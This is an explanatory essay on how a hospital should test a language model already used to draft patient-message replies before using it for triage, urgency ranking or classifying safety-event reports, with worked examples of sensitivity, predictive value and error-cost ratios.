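# Testing a General-Purpose Language Model Before Moving It from Drafting to Triage, Prioritisation or Safety-Event Classification

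## The tasks, the terms and the problem

Many hospitals let patients write to their doctors through a patient portal, a secure website connected to the medical record. Some of these hospitals use a language model to draft the replies. A clinician then reads, corrects and sends each draft. If clinicians find the drafts acceptable, the manager of a clinic with a long inbox may eventually propose that the same model also decide which messages are urgent.

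*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes patients who use the portal for urgent needs, and an urgent message that sits unread for two days can do harm. Using the drafting model to sort messages is appealing because it already receives every message and nobody has to buy or install anything. But the model needs to be tested separately on sorting. Good drafts are weak evidence that it can sort cases, because a clinician repairs a poor draft before it does any damage but may never look at a wrongly sorted case.

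A general-purpose language model is a program that its developers trained on a very large body of text, first to continue whatever text it receives and then to follow instructions. They did not build or test it for one particular decision. *International AI safety report 2025* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes general-purpose AI as systems that can do many different tasks, such as writing, coding, translation and image generation. What the model does depends on the prompt, the text that a person or another program gives it. The same model can be a drafting tool when the prompt is "Draft a reply to this message" and a triage tool when the prompt is "Rate the urgency of this message from 1 to 5".

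Duke University's health system runs a tool of this kind, called Scout, which searches and summarises patient records. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026) write in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* that in Scout "the task's text is its prompt". Over eleven months, 2,635 users entered 46,485 distinct prompts, which asked for summaries, draft notes or judgements about something in the record. Duke lets users save and share prompts, and asks for more evidence as more people use a prompt, so that the hospital approves individual prompts as well as the software.

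Repurposing means giving a model already in use a different task, usually by changing only the prompt. A conventional classifier trained to label reports as severe or not severe can do only that, so a new task used to require collecting labelled examples and training again. That was slow, but it gave the hospital labelled cases for checking the result. Writing a new prompt takes an afternoon and produces no labelled cases.

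### Four tasks

In drafting, a language model takes a patient's message, usually with some of the medical record, and writes a text for a clinician to edit. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) describes how this worked at a Dutch university hospital. Messages fell into four categories (general, results, medications and paperwork), each with its own prompt. The prompt combined instructions with the patient's message and items from the chart, such as age, allergies, medication list and future appointments. OpenAI's GPT-4 then wrote a draft. The clinician saw the message and the draft together and chose to start from the draft or from a blank reply. The system did not let anyone send the draft straight to the patient.

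Triage means assigning a level of urgency to a case. The input is what staff know about one patient at that moment, either a portal message or the symptoms and vital signs a nurse records when the patient arrives at the emergency department. The output is a single level, which determines whether staff see the patient at once or the patient waits. A nurse can check the level, but staff have no reason to open a message early if it is marked "routine".

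Most emergency departments in the United States triage with the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from level 1 (most urgent) to level 5 (least urgent). Researchers who test language models on triage often use it too. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) sets out four questions, which the nurse takes in order:

- Does the patient need a lifesaving intervention immediately? If so, the level is 1.
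- Is the situation high-risk, or is the patient confused, lethargic, or in severe pain or distress? If so, the level is 2.
- How many different kinds of resource will the visit take, such as laboratory tests, imaging or intravenous fluids? None means level 5, one means level 4, more than one means level 3. Several blood tests count as one resource; a blood test and a chest X-ray count as two.
- Are the heart rate, breathing rate or oxygen saturation outside the normal range? If so, the nurse reconsiders and may choose a more urgent level.

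The index therefore uses levels 1 and 2 for patients in danger, and levels 3 to 5 to sort stable patients by the work they are likely to need. A model that rates a level 2 patient as level 3 makes a more serious mistake than one that rates a level 4 patient as level 5, though both are one level off.

The index also does not suit every kind of triage. In *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking*, Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026) judged it a poor fit for grading portal messages because these contain far fewer critical emergencies. With clinicians at a regional medical centre, they wrote a six-level scale, ranging from messages needing emergency attention to those needing no medical attention.

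Prioritisation takes a whole inbox or queue and puts the cases in the order in which staff will handle them. A triage scale leaves ties, since twenty messages may all be rated level 3. To get a full order, Gatto and colleagues give the model two messages at a time, ask which is more urgent, and rank the messages by how often each is chosen. An inbox of 30 messages takes 435 comparisons.

The effect of a low ranking depends on the queue. Clinicians get through a portal inbox within a few days, so a message ranked too low is delayed. Where staff have time only for the top of the list, they may never read a low-ranked case.

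Safety-event classification assigns a category to a safety-event report, which is a written account by staff of an incident that harmed or could have harmed someone. *Machine Learning to Prioritize High-Severity Patient Safety Events for Institutional Investigation* (Chen, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes how a large Canadian health system does this. Patient safety specialists screen incoming reports for any that might be severe. A committee of clinicians, safety specialists and managers then reviews those and labels each one high severity, low severity, near miss or no safety concern. The paper proposes models to support the first screening, with the committee still making the final decision.

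The same reports can also be used for a quite different task, classifying whether an event is reportable under state policy. *PSEBench* (Han, Young and colleagues, 2026) contains test cases built around Minnesota's list of 29 reportable adverse health events. The model receives a report and the state's policy, and answers "reportable", "non-reportable" or "uncertain", with the clause that applies. It may request missing facts before answering, and cases marked "uncertain" should go to a person. There is no particular reason to expect a prompt that works for severity to work for this task.

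Even severity depends on which definition a hospital adopts. The Oregon Patient Safety Commission, in *What was the extent of harm to the patient?*, defines severe harm as bodily injury that "interferes significantly with functional ability or quality of life". Moderate harm also adversely affects function or quality of life, but to a lesser degree. The classifier has to distinguish the two from a few paragraphs that a nurse typed at the end of a shift.

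The running example is an invented hospital group that receives 10,000 safety-event reports a year. Of these, 100 (1%) describe severe harm, and the group wants the model that drafts its letters to flag them. The 1% rate is realistic, since Chen and colleagues count 1,037 high-severity events among 101,239 reports, though they have to assume that reports not sent to the committee were not severe.

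### Validation and the basic measures

Validation is evidence that a system does a stated task well enough on the cases it will meet. It applies to a particular intended use, meaning the task, users, inputs and setting for which the system was offered and tested. The Emergency Severity Index, for example, has a narrow intended use. According to the Emergency Nurses Association, it is for nurses with experience of both emergency care and triage. It was tested at the point of triage and was not developed to track changes after a doctor or other provider has seen the patient.

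Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues similarly state that their drafting tool has no medical purpose and gives no decision support, and they therefore place it outside the European rules on medical devices. A tool that decides which patient is urgent could hardly be described that way. The review *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* also treats autonomous triage as going beyond supervised drafting.

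To score a model, a tester needs a reference label for every case, which is the answer that counts as correct. Chen and colleagues used the committee's verdict. Gatto and colleagues inferred most of their labels from a clinician's reply, so a message counted as level 1 if the reply told the sender to go to the emergency department. Reference labels can be wrong, in which case a correct answer from the model counts as an error.

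Suppose a tester has 100 cases, 10 of them urgent according to the reference labels, and the model flags 17.

| | Urgent | Not urgent | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model flags the case | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Model does not flag it | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of urgent cases that the model flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-urgent cases that it leaves unflagged, here 81 of 90, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are urgent, here 8 of 17, or 47%. Prevalence is the share of all cases that are urgent, here 10%. Sensitivity matters most to a patient with an urgent problem, while the nurse who opens the flagged messages will notice the positive predictive value first.

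Positive predictive value falls sharply when prevalence is low. Suppose the model has the same sensitivity and specificity on the hospital group's 10,000 reports, where prevalence is 1%. It flags 80 of the 100 severe reports and misses 20. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 others. Staff now open 1,070 reports to find 80 severe ones, so the positive predictive value has dropped from 47% to about 7%, although sensitivity and specificity have not changed. Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is no help here because a model that flagged nothing would score 99%.

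Many models produce a score, and the tester chooses the cut-off above which a case is flagged. A lower cut-off catches more urgent cases but also flags more non-urgent ones, so a sensitivity figure means little without the specificity at the same cut-off.

Under-triage is rating a case as less urgent than it is, and over-triage is rating it as more urgent. An under-triaged patient may wait longer because staff put others first, as *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* explains. Over-triage uses up attention that another patient needed. On a scale with several levels, a tester can count every disagreement or first group the levels into two categories. *Validation of the Gothenburg obstetric triage system* groups red and orange as urgent and yellow, green and blue as non-urgent.

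Researchers use different denominators to calculate published rates of under-triage and over-triage. *Calculating trauma triage precision* defines over-triage as the share of flagged patients who did not need the flag, which in the table is 9 of 17, or 53%. *Evaluating performance and potential clinical benefit*, a study of a Swedish model for injured patients, divides by everyone who was not severely injured, which here gives 9 of 90, or 10%. Under-triage rates also depend on the denominator. The 2 missed cases are 20% of the urgent cases but about 2% of the 83 unflagged ones. *Trauma triage criteria as predictors of severe injury* reports two under-triage rates for the same missed patients, each with a different denominator. A hospital should check which denominator a published figure uses before comparing its own model with it.

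### Generalisation, subgroup bias and robustness

All of these figures describe one set of cases. If the hospital group calculates them on last year's reports from its main site, it still will not know how well the model will perform elsewhere, which people it fails for, or how easily its answers change.

Generalisation is whether a model works on other cases of the same task. The tester takes cases from another site, a later period or a different population and checks whether sensitivity and specificity fall. In triage, the labels can change as well as the cases. Gatto and colleagues point out that clinicians of different specialties, or in rural and urban practices, have different notions of an urgent message. The same answers from a model can therefore match the judgement of staff at one hospital but not at another.

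A test for subgroup bias checks whether the model works equally well for different people with the same need. The tester divides the cases by, say, age, sex, ethnicity or language and compares the errors. Suppose that, of 100 severe reports, 80 concern patients who speak the local language and 20 concern patients who do not. If the model flags 70 of the 80 and 10 of the 20, its overall sensitivity is 80%, but it misses half of the severe reports about patients who do not speak the language. Guo and colleagues' questions for future research include whether automated triage pushes messages from underserved patients down the queue.

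Robustness means that the model ignores irrelevant details. To test it, the tester makes a change to a case that should not matter, such as adding a spelling mistake or swapping two sentences, and checks whether the answer changes. This needs no reference label, since the two answers only have to agree. For example, when a model compares two messages, its choice can depend on which comes first in the prompt, so Gatto and colleagues have one of their models judge each pair in both orders.

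Tests for robustness and subgroup bias can use the same reports. If a tester changes only the patient's sex in a report where sex has no medical bearing, and the flag disappears, the model has failed on robustness. If the flag disappears more often for one sex than for the other over many such reports, that is evidence of subgroup bias.

None of the three replaces the basic measures. A model that marks every report "not severe" has a sensitivity of zero, even though it performs identically at every site, treats all groups alike and never changes its answer when someone rewords a sentence.

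## Why good drafts do not show that a model can sort cases

When someone proposes using the hospital group's drafting model to flag severe safety-event reports, staff will already know how often they keep its draft letters, how much they change them and whether they like the tone. Researchers have collected the same kind of evidence on replies to patients, and much of it is favourable, but almost none of it concerns whether a model puts a case in the right category.

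### What the drafting studies measured

*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In most of the studies, clinicians or lay readers rated drafts outside live care. Overall, raters judged the drafts empathetic and about as good as replies by human experts.

In live use, clinicians took up only a minority of drafts. In three studies in the review, they used 12%, 17.5% and 20%. Clinicians in the 20% study reported a lighter task load and less exhaustion but spent as long on replies as before. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 professionals at a New York health system, who used 19.4% of the drafts. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. According to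 NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, response times still improved by 7%. Across 35 drafting studies, Guo and colleagues found the same mixture of good ratings and low use, and clinicians edited nearly every draft before sending it.

These measures suit a tool whose output a person will check, but a tester can calculate all of them without knowing whether any message was urgent. If 80% of the hospital group's staff like the letters, we still can't estimate the model's sensitivity, which depends entirely on how it classifies the 100 severe reports.

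### Many good replies, one correct label

Two doctors can answer the same message about back pain differently. One asks whether the patient's legs feel numb, the other offers an appointment on Thursday, and both replies may be fine. But if they have to choose an urgency level for the message and the reference label is level 2, level 4 is wrong however well the doctor explains it.

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, measured how widely good replies vary. They used 146,000 conversations from a large health system's portal, each a patient's message and a clinician's reply. They trained models on 144,000 and drew test cases from the rest. Patients received none of the drafts.

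The researchers trained a second language model as a judge to match each draft, sentence by sentence, with a clinician's own reply to the message. They used the matches to calculate recall and precision. Recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft covers, so low recall means a lot of typing. Precision is the share of the draft that the clinician would keep, so low precision means a lot of deleting. The score is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). For example, if a clinician wants to send four sentences and a ten-sentence draft contains two of them, recall is 0.5, precision is 0.2 and the score is about 0.29.

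The best commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.26 with a prompt that explained what kinds of content clinicians put in their replies. Three of the clinicians answered the same 40 messages, and when Seegmiller and colleagues scored one clinician's reply as if it were a draft for another, the average was 0.24. Gemini's drafts were therefore about as close to a given clinician's reply as a colleague's reply would have been. The clinicians agreed better on the kinds of content to include, such as reassurance, a question about symptoms or a plan for tests, with a score of 0.62.

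So a model can draft as well as a colleague by this measure and still match only a quarter of what a particular clinician would have written. Clinicians also disagree about urgency, but that disagreement matters to the patient, because the less urgent level means a longer wait.

### Who sees the mistake

A clinician has a drafted letter open and can correct a wrong dose, while nobody has a particular reason to open an unflagged report. But the chance to correct a draft is worth less than it seems. Biro and Ratwani, in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, describe an experiment that they and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 AI-generated drafts of replies to patients and asked them to edit and "send" them. Four drafts contained errors:

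- a typing error in the name of a medicine;
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination;
- a failure to treat the signs of a possible blood clot as urgent;
- a reply that put a child's symptoms down to a stomach bug, when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that needs urgent treatment.

The 20 physicians missed about two-thirds of the errors in the drafts, and only one physician caught all four. At least 13 of the 20 missed each error, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that 35% to 45% of the physicians sent the erroneous drafts unedited. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts and 75% called them safe to use.

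This was a simulation with 20 doctors, and the researchers chose the drafts, so it does not show how often real drafts contain such errors. But it suggests that acceptance is a poor measure of whether drafts are safe. A hospital that ran the same exercise as a pilot, without knowing about the four errors, would have recorded that the tool was popular and that most of its doctors considered it safe.

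Two of the four errors were also misjudgements of urgency. A reply to a patient with symptoms nearly always contains such a judgement, since it tells the patient to come in now, book an appointment or wait. Most of the physicians left these two errors uncorrected. The drafts would still count as successes in a log of drafts that staff had used, and a manager might cite that log as evidence that the model can do triage.

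### Common faults and rare ones

A drafting model's usual faults appear in most of its drafts. Seegmiller and colleagues found that models without adaptation put a medical assessment, such as an explanation of a test result, into 89% of their drafts, while clinicians put one into 34% of their replies. For treatment plans, the figures were 82% and 19%. A clinician who reads fifty drafts will notice that the model explains and recommends too much, and can ask for a better prompt.

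A model can sort refill requests, appointment changes and minor rashes perfectly and still get the few messages that matter most wrong. Reading fifty of its decisions may not reveal these errors. At the hospital group, where 1% of reports are severe, a random sample of fifty will more often than not contain no severe reports.

Drafts can also have rare and dangerous faults. In one study that Hu and colleagues reviewed, which used 100 invented messages from cancer patients, about 7% of the drafts carried a risk of severe harm or death. The physicians in the study still reported that the drafts made them more efficient. Both findings can be true because efficiency depends on the typical draft, unlike sensitivity, which is the share of true cases that a model detects.

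### A draft can leave the question open

Suppose a patient writes that one calf has been sore since a long flight. This could be a strained muscle or a blood clot. A draft reply can cover both by telling the patient to go to the emergency department today if the leg is swollen or they are short of breath, and otherwise to rest it and write again on Monday. It can also ask whether the leg is swollen. A triage level can't include conditional advice or a question.

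In the data of Seegmiller and colleagues, 36% of clinicians' replies contained a question about symptoms and 30% a question about medication, compared with 2% and 5% of the unadapted models' replies. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives an example from the study. A 32-year-old woman who was taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI draft was about adjusting her diet, while the physician asked whether she might be pregnant.

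In drafting, this tendency means an extra minute of typing for the physician. In triage, the missing fact may decide the level, and a model that seldom detects missing facts will assign a level anyway. A hospital can add an "uncertain" category, like the one in PSEBench, but must then test whether the model uses it when it should. The drafting figures give some reason to doubt that it will, though prompts and training help. The researchers' best training method raised the share of drafts with a question about symptoms to 29%.

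### What happens when models rank messages by urgency

The direct evidence on sorting patient messages looks quite different from the drafting evidence. Gatto and colleagues tested their pairwise method, in which a model repeatedly decides which of two messages is more urgent, on a collection of 1,569 messages they call PMR-Bench. Of these, 1,121 come from a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer medical questions, 388 are real portal messages from a regional hospital, and clinical experts wrote the other 60. The portal and expert-written messages come with information from a patient's record.

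For each pair of messages, the researchers ask the model whether the second should be attended to before the first, and record the probability it assigns to "yes". They then swap the messages and ask again. The model is right if it assigned a higher probability to "yes" when the more urgent message was second. Guessing would be right half the time.

The researchers graded each pair's difficulty by how far apart the two messages were on their six-level scale. Easy pairs are at least four levels apart, medium pairs two or three, and hard pairs less than two. The table shows the share of pairs that Qwen3-8B, a small general-purpose model from the Chinese company Alibaba, got right. "Trained" means the researchers had further trained the model on pairs of messages with known urgency.

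| Messages | Qwen3-8B | Easy | Medium | Hard | All pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit | Off the shelf | 85% | 73% | 68% | 74% |
| Reddit | Trained | 90% | 75% | 69% | 76% |
| Expert-written | Off the shelf | 80% | 74% | 55% | 67% |
| Expert-written | Trained | 83% | 68% | 52% | 64% |
| Real portal | Off the shelf | 88% | 72% | 60% | 68% |
| Real portal | Trained | 92% | 80% | 64% | 74% |

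Accuracy drops steeply as the two messages get closer in urgency. On real portal messages, the off-the-shelf model was right on 88% of the easy pairs but only 60% of the hard ones, where guessing would get 50%. Of the 566 real test pairs, 241 were hard and 51 were easy. A manager who tries the model on chest pain versus a repeat prescription is testing it on an easy pair and will overestimate its accuracy.

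Training on the task usually helped, but by very different amounts. After training, MedGemma-27B, a larger model that Google built for medical text, got 88% of all pairs right on the Reddit messages, up from 76%, and 77% on the real ones, up from 68%. On the expert-written messages it gained only one percentage point, and Qwen3-8B got slightly worse. The training half of that set was a single inbox of 30 messages, which gave the models very little to learn from. The labelling also differed. Clinicians compared the expert-written messages directly, whereas a language model inferred the urgency of the Reddit and real messages from clinicians' replies, so part of the gain on those two sets could come from learning the quirks of that labelling.

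Gatto and colleagues also had the models sort whole inboxes of about 30 messages. Their score rises when urgent messages are near the top and falls when they are near the bottom, so a random order would average zero. When only the ten messages at each end of the real inbox were counted, Qwen3-8B scored 0.52 off the shelf and 0.77 after training. Its score rose by 0.10 on each of the other two inboxes, including the expert-written one, even though its accuracy on single pairs had dipped. A hospital should therefore measure the output that staff will see.

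Writing out a chain of reasoning before answering often improves a model's answers to difficult questions. But Qwen3-32B, a larger model of the same family, got only 53% of the real pairs right with reasoning, compared with 70% without it. The scoring explains part of the drop. With reasoning, the model gave only a yes or no, so if it said "yes" in both orders, the pair was a tie and counted as wrong. The model still contradicted itself in those cases, and an inbox tool would have to handle such contradictions.

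Most of these were fairly small models that a hospital can run on its own computers. The real messages could not leave a secure machine, which ruled out the large commercial models. A current commercial model might well do better, but a hospital that wants to use one would have to test how much better.

No study here compares the same model's results on drafting and urgency ranking. The closest evidence comes from the two Dartmouth papers, which both include Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. Without any adaptation, GPT-OSS scored 0.05 on drafting, well below the average of 0.16 for three small models that included Qwen3-8B. Despite its low drafting score, GPT-OSS ranked the Reddit messages better than Qwen3-8B did (77% to 74%), though it ranked the expert-written ones worse (59% to 67%). Two models are far too few to establish a pattern, and a proper comparison would need a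 dozen or more models tested on the same messages.

### Why people expect the skill to carry over

The proposal to reuse a drafting model sounds reasonable despite this thin evidence, and the way people draw conclusions from a model's answers may help explain why. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants in an online survey first estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly. They then saw its answer to another question and could revise their estimate. The survey produced 18,972 such examples, with questions from 79 tasks in two standard test collections, in subjects ranging from law to arithmetic.

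Most random pairs of questions left people's estimates unchanged. For example, a correct answer about a television comedy did not affect what they expected in arithmetic. When people did generalise, they did so consistently enough for BERT, a small language model, to predict it from the text of the two questions. Its predictions also suggest that people are more likely to revise their estimates after a wrong answer (46% on average) than after a right one (32%). This should worry anyone who plans to learn from experience with a sorting model, because staff may never see its wrong answers.

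The paper also shows how such expectations affect results. An ordinary test fixes in advance how often each question x comes up, p(x). A model f's score is the sum of p(x) · t(x) over all questions, where t(x) is 1 if the model answers x correctly and 0 if it does not. In real use, people choose the questions based on what they have seen of the model. The score is then the sum of h(x | f) · t(x), where h(x | f) is how often people give question x to model f.

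A more capable model can therefore make more mistakes in use. In the paper's example, one model can do only arithmetic, and its users soon realise this and give it nothing else. Another model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Its users see it solve the advanced problems, assume that it can do all of mathematics, and get wrong answers whenever they ask for single-variable calculus.

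Vafa and colleagues then checked eight real models for this effect, using BERT's predictions to stand in for people's expectations. When right and wrong answers counted equally, expectations fitted GPT-4 best, with a score of 0.569. When wrong answers counted so heavily that a user would need to be 99% confident before relying on the model, GPT-4 came last, at 0.379. But the best score under that weighting was only 0.392, so the reversal is small, and all eight models date from 2024 or earlier. I put more weight on the simpler finding that people extrapolate from single answers in predictable ways, although the participants were judging exam questions and nobody has run the same experiment with hospital managers and portal messages.

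A nurse who can clearly explain the signs of sepsis can normally recognise them in a patient, and professional examinations depend on that link. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether it holds for language models. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The researchers then asked them whether particular examples were instances of each concept. Even for concepts they had defined correctly, the models were wrong on a little over a quarter of these questions. Random guessing would have been wrong on half.

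The experiment shows that a good explanation of a concept is a poor guide to whether the model will apply it correctly. It does not show that models are better at writing than at classifying, because the models also failed at 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example of their own. None of the concepts was medical, and newer models have replaced all seven that were tested, so the size of the gap today is unknown. But a drafting model that writes an excellent leaflet on when to seek emergency care has shown that it can explain the criteria, as the tested models did with their definitions. The hospital has not yet tested whether it can apply those criteria to cases.

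### How much drafting skill should count

Drafting skill is still some evidence that a model can triage, because both tasks require it to follow what the patient wrote and know something about medicine. General ability also tends to carry across medical tasks. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports on a study in *Nature Medicine* in which general-purpose models outperformed specialised clinical tools on three benchmarks, from licensing questions to open-ended medical conversations.

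*MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing models on both kinds of work. It tested nine models on 35 sets of test cases covering five categories of medical task. DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini led in most categories, whether the task was to write something or to reach a decision. In PMR-Bench, too, the version of Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got 70% of the real pairs right, against 66% for the version with 4 billion. If a hospital knows only that one model drafts much better than another, its best guess is that the better drafter will also sort cases better.

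That bet is about which model is likely to be better, but the hospital needs to know whether the better one is good enough. In MedHELM, the nine models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on communication with patients, but only between 0.53 and 0.63 on administration and workflow. Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, scored 0.81 on communication and 0.53 on administration. Assigning billing codes to clinical notes, which is a labelling task, was among the models' worst tasks. Some of the gap may come from the marking, since three language models graded the free text while closed questions had a fixed answer. Administration also covers much more than judging urgency. Still, anyone who had estimated these models' administration scores from their writing would have guessed far too high.

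More generally, good drafts should not raise confidence in a model's sorting by much, because they are strong evidence only if models that sort badly also tend to draft badly. Nearly all recent models write acceptable replies, as the communication scores in MedHELM suggest, so acceptable drafts cannot distinguish a model that would flag 95 of the hospital group's 100 severe reports from one that would flag 60.

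Training on the task itself can also matter more than general ability. After training on pairs of messages, the Qwen3 version with 4 billion parameters got 75% of the real portal pairs right, five percentage points more than a version eight times its size without that training. Guo and colleagues mention a language classifier trained specifically to route patient messages, which shortened response times in live use and remained highly accurate across message categories. Both models depended on labelled messages, and the hospital group's old letters have no severity labels.

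An organisation can reasonably use its experience with drafting to choose which model to test first. A model that keeps misreading what patients wrote when it drafts replies is probably not worth testing.

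## Defining the new task and who must validate it

Once the hospital group has chosen a model to try on its safety-event reports, it should write a one-page definition of the task before anyone prompts the model. Without one, nobody can say which of the model's answers are wrong, and a team that looks at the answers first will be tempted to define the task as whatever the model happens to do well.

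| Entry | The hospital group's definition |
| --- | --- |
| Decision | Which new reports a patient safety specialist reads on the day they arrive |
| Permitted labels | "Severe": the patient died or suffered a bodily injury that significantly affects function or quality of life. "Not severe": a lesser injury, no injury or a near miss. "Cannot tell": the report leaves the outcome open |
| Information available | The full text of the report as staff filed it, with the ward and the date, and nothing that anyone adds later |
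| Who acts | The specialist on duty reads every report labelled "severe" or "cannot tell" that day. The safety team reads the rest within 30 days |
| Cost of errors | One missed severe report counts as much as 50 false alarms |
| What the model must beat | The present system, in which the person filing the report picks a severity from a menu and specialists start with the reports marked severe |

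The decision is which reports to read first. If the group had written only "classify reports by severity", the label might also have been used for annual statistics or to start formal investigations, and those uses need different levels of accuracy. A missed report and a false alarm cancel each other out in a yearly total, but not in a reading queue.

The label criteria have to settle awkward cases. A near miss that could have killed someone is "not severe" under this definition, because the criterion is harm that happened. A report that ends with the patient's transfer to intensive care gets "cannot tell". Two or three specialists can test the criteria on thirty old reports in an afternoon, and wherever they disagree, the wording probably needs work. The group also has to decide how to score "cannot tell". A specialist reads those reports the same day, so they count as flagged, and a model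 that overuses the label produces more false alarms. The next section covers where the reference labels for the real test should come from.

The entry on information rules out the common shortcut of testing the model on closed files, because those files may contain investigation findings that the model will not have when a new report arrives.

How bad a miss is depends on who acts on the output. Here, someone still reads a missed report within 30 days. If the group later stops reading unflagged reports to save time, nobody will ever read a missed report. The group would then need a new definition and a new cost ratio, even though the prompt and the model would be the same.

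### Agreeing on the cost of each error

A ratio of 50 to 1 means the group has agreed to read up to 50 false alarms to have one more severe report read on the day it arrives. If a specialist takes five minutes to read a report, 50 false alarms take a little over four hours. Those who will answer for a missed report and those who will have to read the false alarms should agree on the ratio, ideally with someone who can speak for patients. They should do this before they see any results, because afterwards it is easy to find a ratio that favours the model.

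Suppose the group can run the model at two cut-offs. The higher gives the 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity used earlier, and the lower gives 95% and 70%. Suppose also that the current menu catches 60 of the 100 severe reports and wrongly marks 200 others as severe. The total harm, measured in false alarms, is the ratio times the number of missed reports, plus the number of false alarms.

| Option | Missed | False alarms | Cost at 10 to 1 | Cost at 50 to 1 | Cost at 200 to 1 |
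| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flag nothing | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Present menu | 40 | 200 | 600 | 2,200 | 8,200 |
| Model, higher cut-off | 20 | 990 | 1,190 | 1,990 | 4,990 |
| Model, lower cut-off | 5 | 2,970 | 3,020 | 3,220 | 3,970 |
| Flag everything | 0 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 9,900 |

At 10 to 1 the group should keep its menu. At 50 to 1 the model is slightly better at the higher cut-off, and at 200 to 1 it is better at the lower one. The menu and the higher cut-off break even at about 40 to 1, which is so close to the agreed ratio that the group can't claim the model is an improvement if half of the safety team would have preferred 30 to 1. The group should know this before anyone debates small differences in sensitivity.

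The 50-to-1 ratio also implies a cut-off. If a report has probability p of being severe, leaving it unflagged has an expected loss of 50 × p, and flagging it has an expected loss of 1 × (1 − p). Flagging has the lower expected loss when p is above 1/51, or about 2%. The specialists should therefore expect to open reports that are probably not severe, and if nobody warns them, they may conclude that the model is broken. The calculation is valid only if the model's probabilities are roughly right, which the group would have to check.

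### How costs change which model is best

With more than two labels, each combination of true label and model's answer needs its own penalty. Gabriel and Olawuyi (2026) show how this works for triage in Nigerian primary care in *IyawoBench v2.0*. They tested three models on 200 invented patients with feverish illnesses, generated from statistics on 1,200 real visits to 19 health centres. For each patient, the models chose between treatment at the centre, same-day referral to hospital and immediate referral. According to clinical guidelines, 40 patients could be treated at the centre, 60 needed same-day referral and 100 needed immediate referral.

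These are the costs for what Gabriel and Olawuyi call the balanced scenario:

| Patient's true need | Model: treat here | Model: refer today | Model: refer now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treat here | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Refer today | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Refer now | 20 | 8 | 0 |

Treating an emergency patient at the centre carries a penalty of 20, and sending a patient to hospital immediately when this is unnecessary carries a penalty of 3. The total penalty for all answers is divided by 200 to give the average per patient. Two other scenarios use different penalties. In the emergency-focused scenario, the penalty for keeping an emergency patient at the centre is 50 and the penalty for unnecessary referrals is low. In the system-sustainability scenario, hospitals are nearly full, so the penalty for an unnecessary immediate referral is 8 and the penalty for a missed emergency is only moderate.

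The three models made very different mistakes:

| Model | Refer now (100 patients) | Refer today (60 patients) | Treat here (40 patients) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 right | 5 right, 51 referred at once, 4 kept at the centre | 21 right |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 right | 5 right, 34 referred at once, 21 kept at the centre | 31 right |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 right, 77 referred that day | 31 right, 29 kept at the centre | 38 right |

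Gabriel and Olawuyi report a different best model for each scenario: Claude Sonnet 4.6 when emergencies matter most, the small Llama 3.1 8B when hospitals are nearly full, and Llama 3.3 70B in the balanced case. Claude sends too many people to hospital and the small Llama sends too few, so it makes sense that the choice between them depends on how heavily each error is weighted.

Some of this result is weaker than it looks, because a rule that ignores the patient did better than the best model in one scenario and about as well in another. In the emergency-focused scenario, referring every patient at once had an average cost of 0.70, lower than Claude's 0.91. When hospitals were nearly full, referring every patient the same day came within 0.02 of the small Llama. Comparing models only with each other would miss this, so the definition needs an entry for what the model must beat.

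The balanced result doesn't follow from the published numbers. Gabriel and Olawuyi report average costs of 1.86 for Llama 3.3 70B and 1.91 for Claude. But applying their cost table to their own counts gives between 0.91 and 1.00 for Llama 3.3 70B and between 0.71 and 0.90 for Claude, depending on how urgently each model referred the patients who could have stayed. Claude's average is lower either way, so there are two different winners among the models, not three. The paper also lists Llama 3.3 70B among the models that systematically downgrade emergencies, though it classified all 100 emergencies correctly. Gabriel and Olawuyi both work for Iyawo Health, which runs a clinical AI platform in Nigeria, and they describe their cost weights as illustrative.

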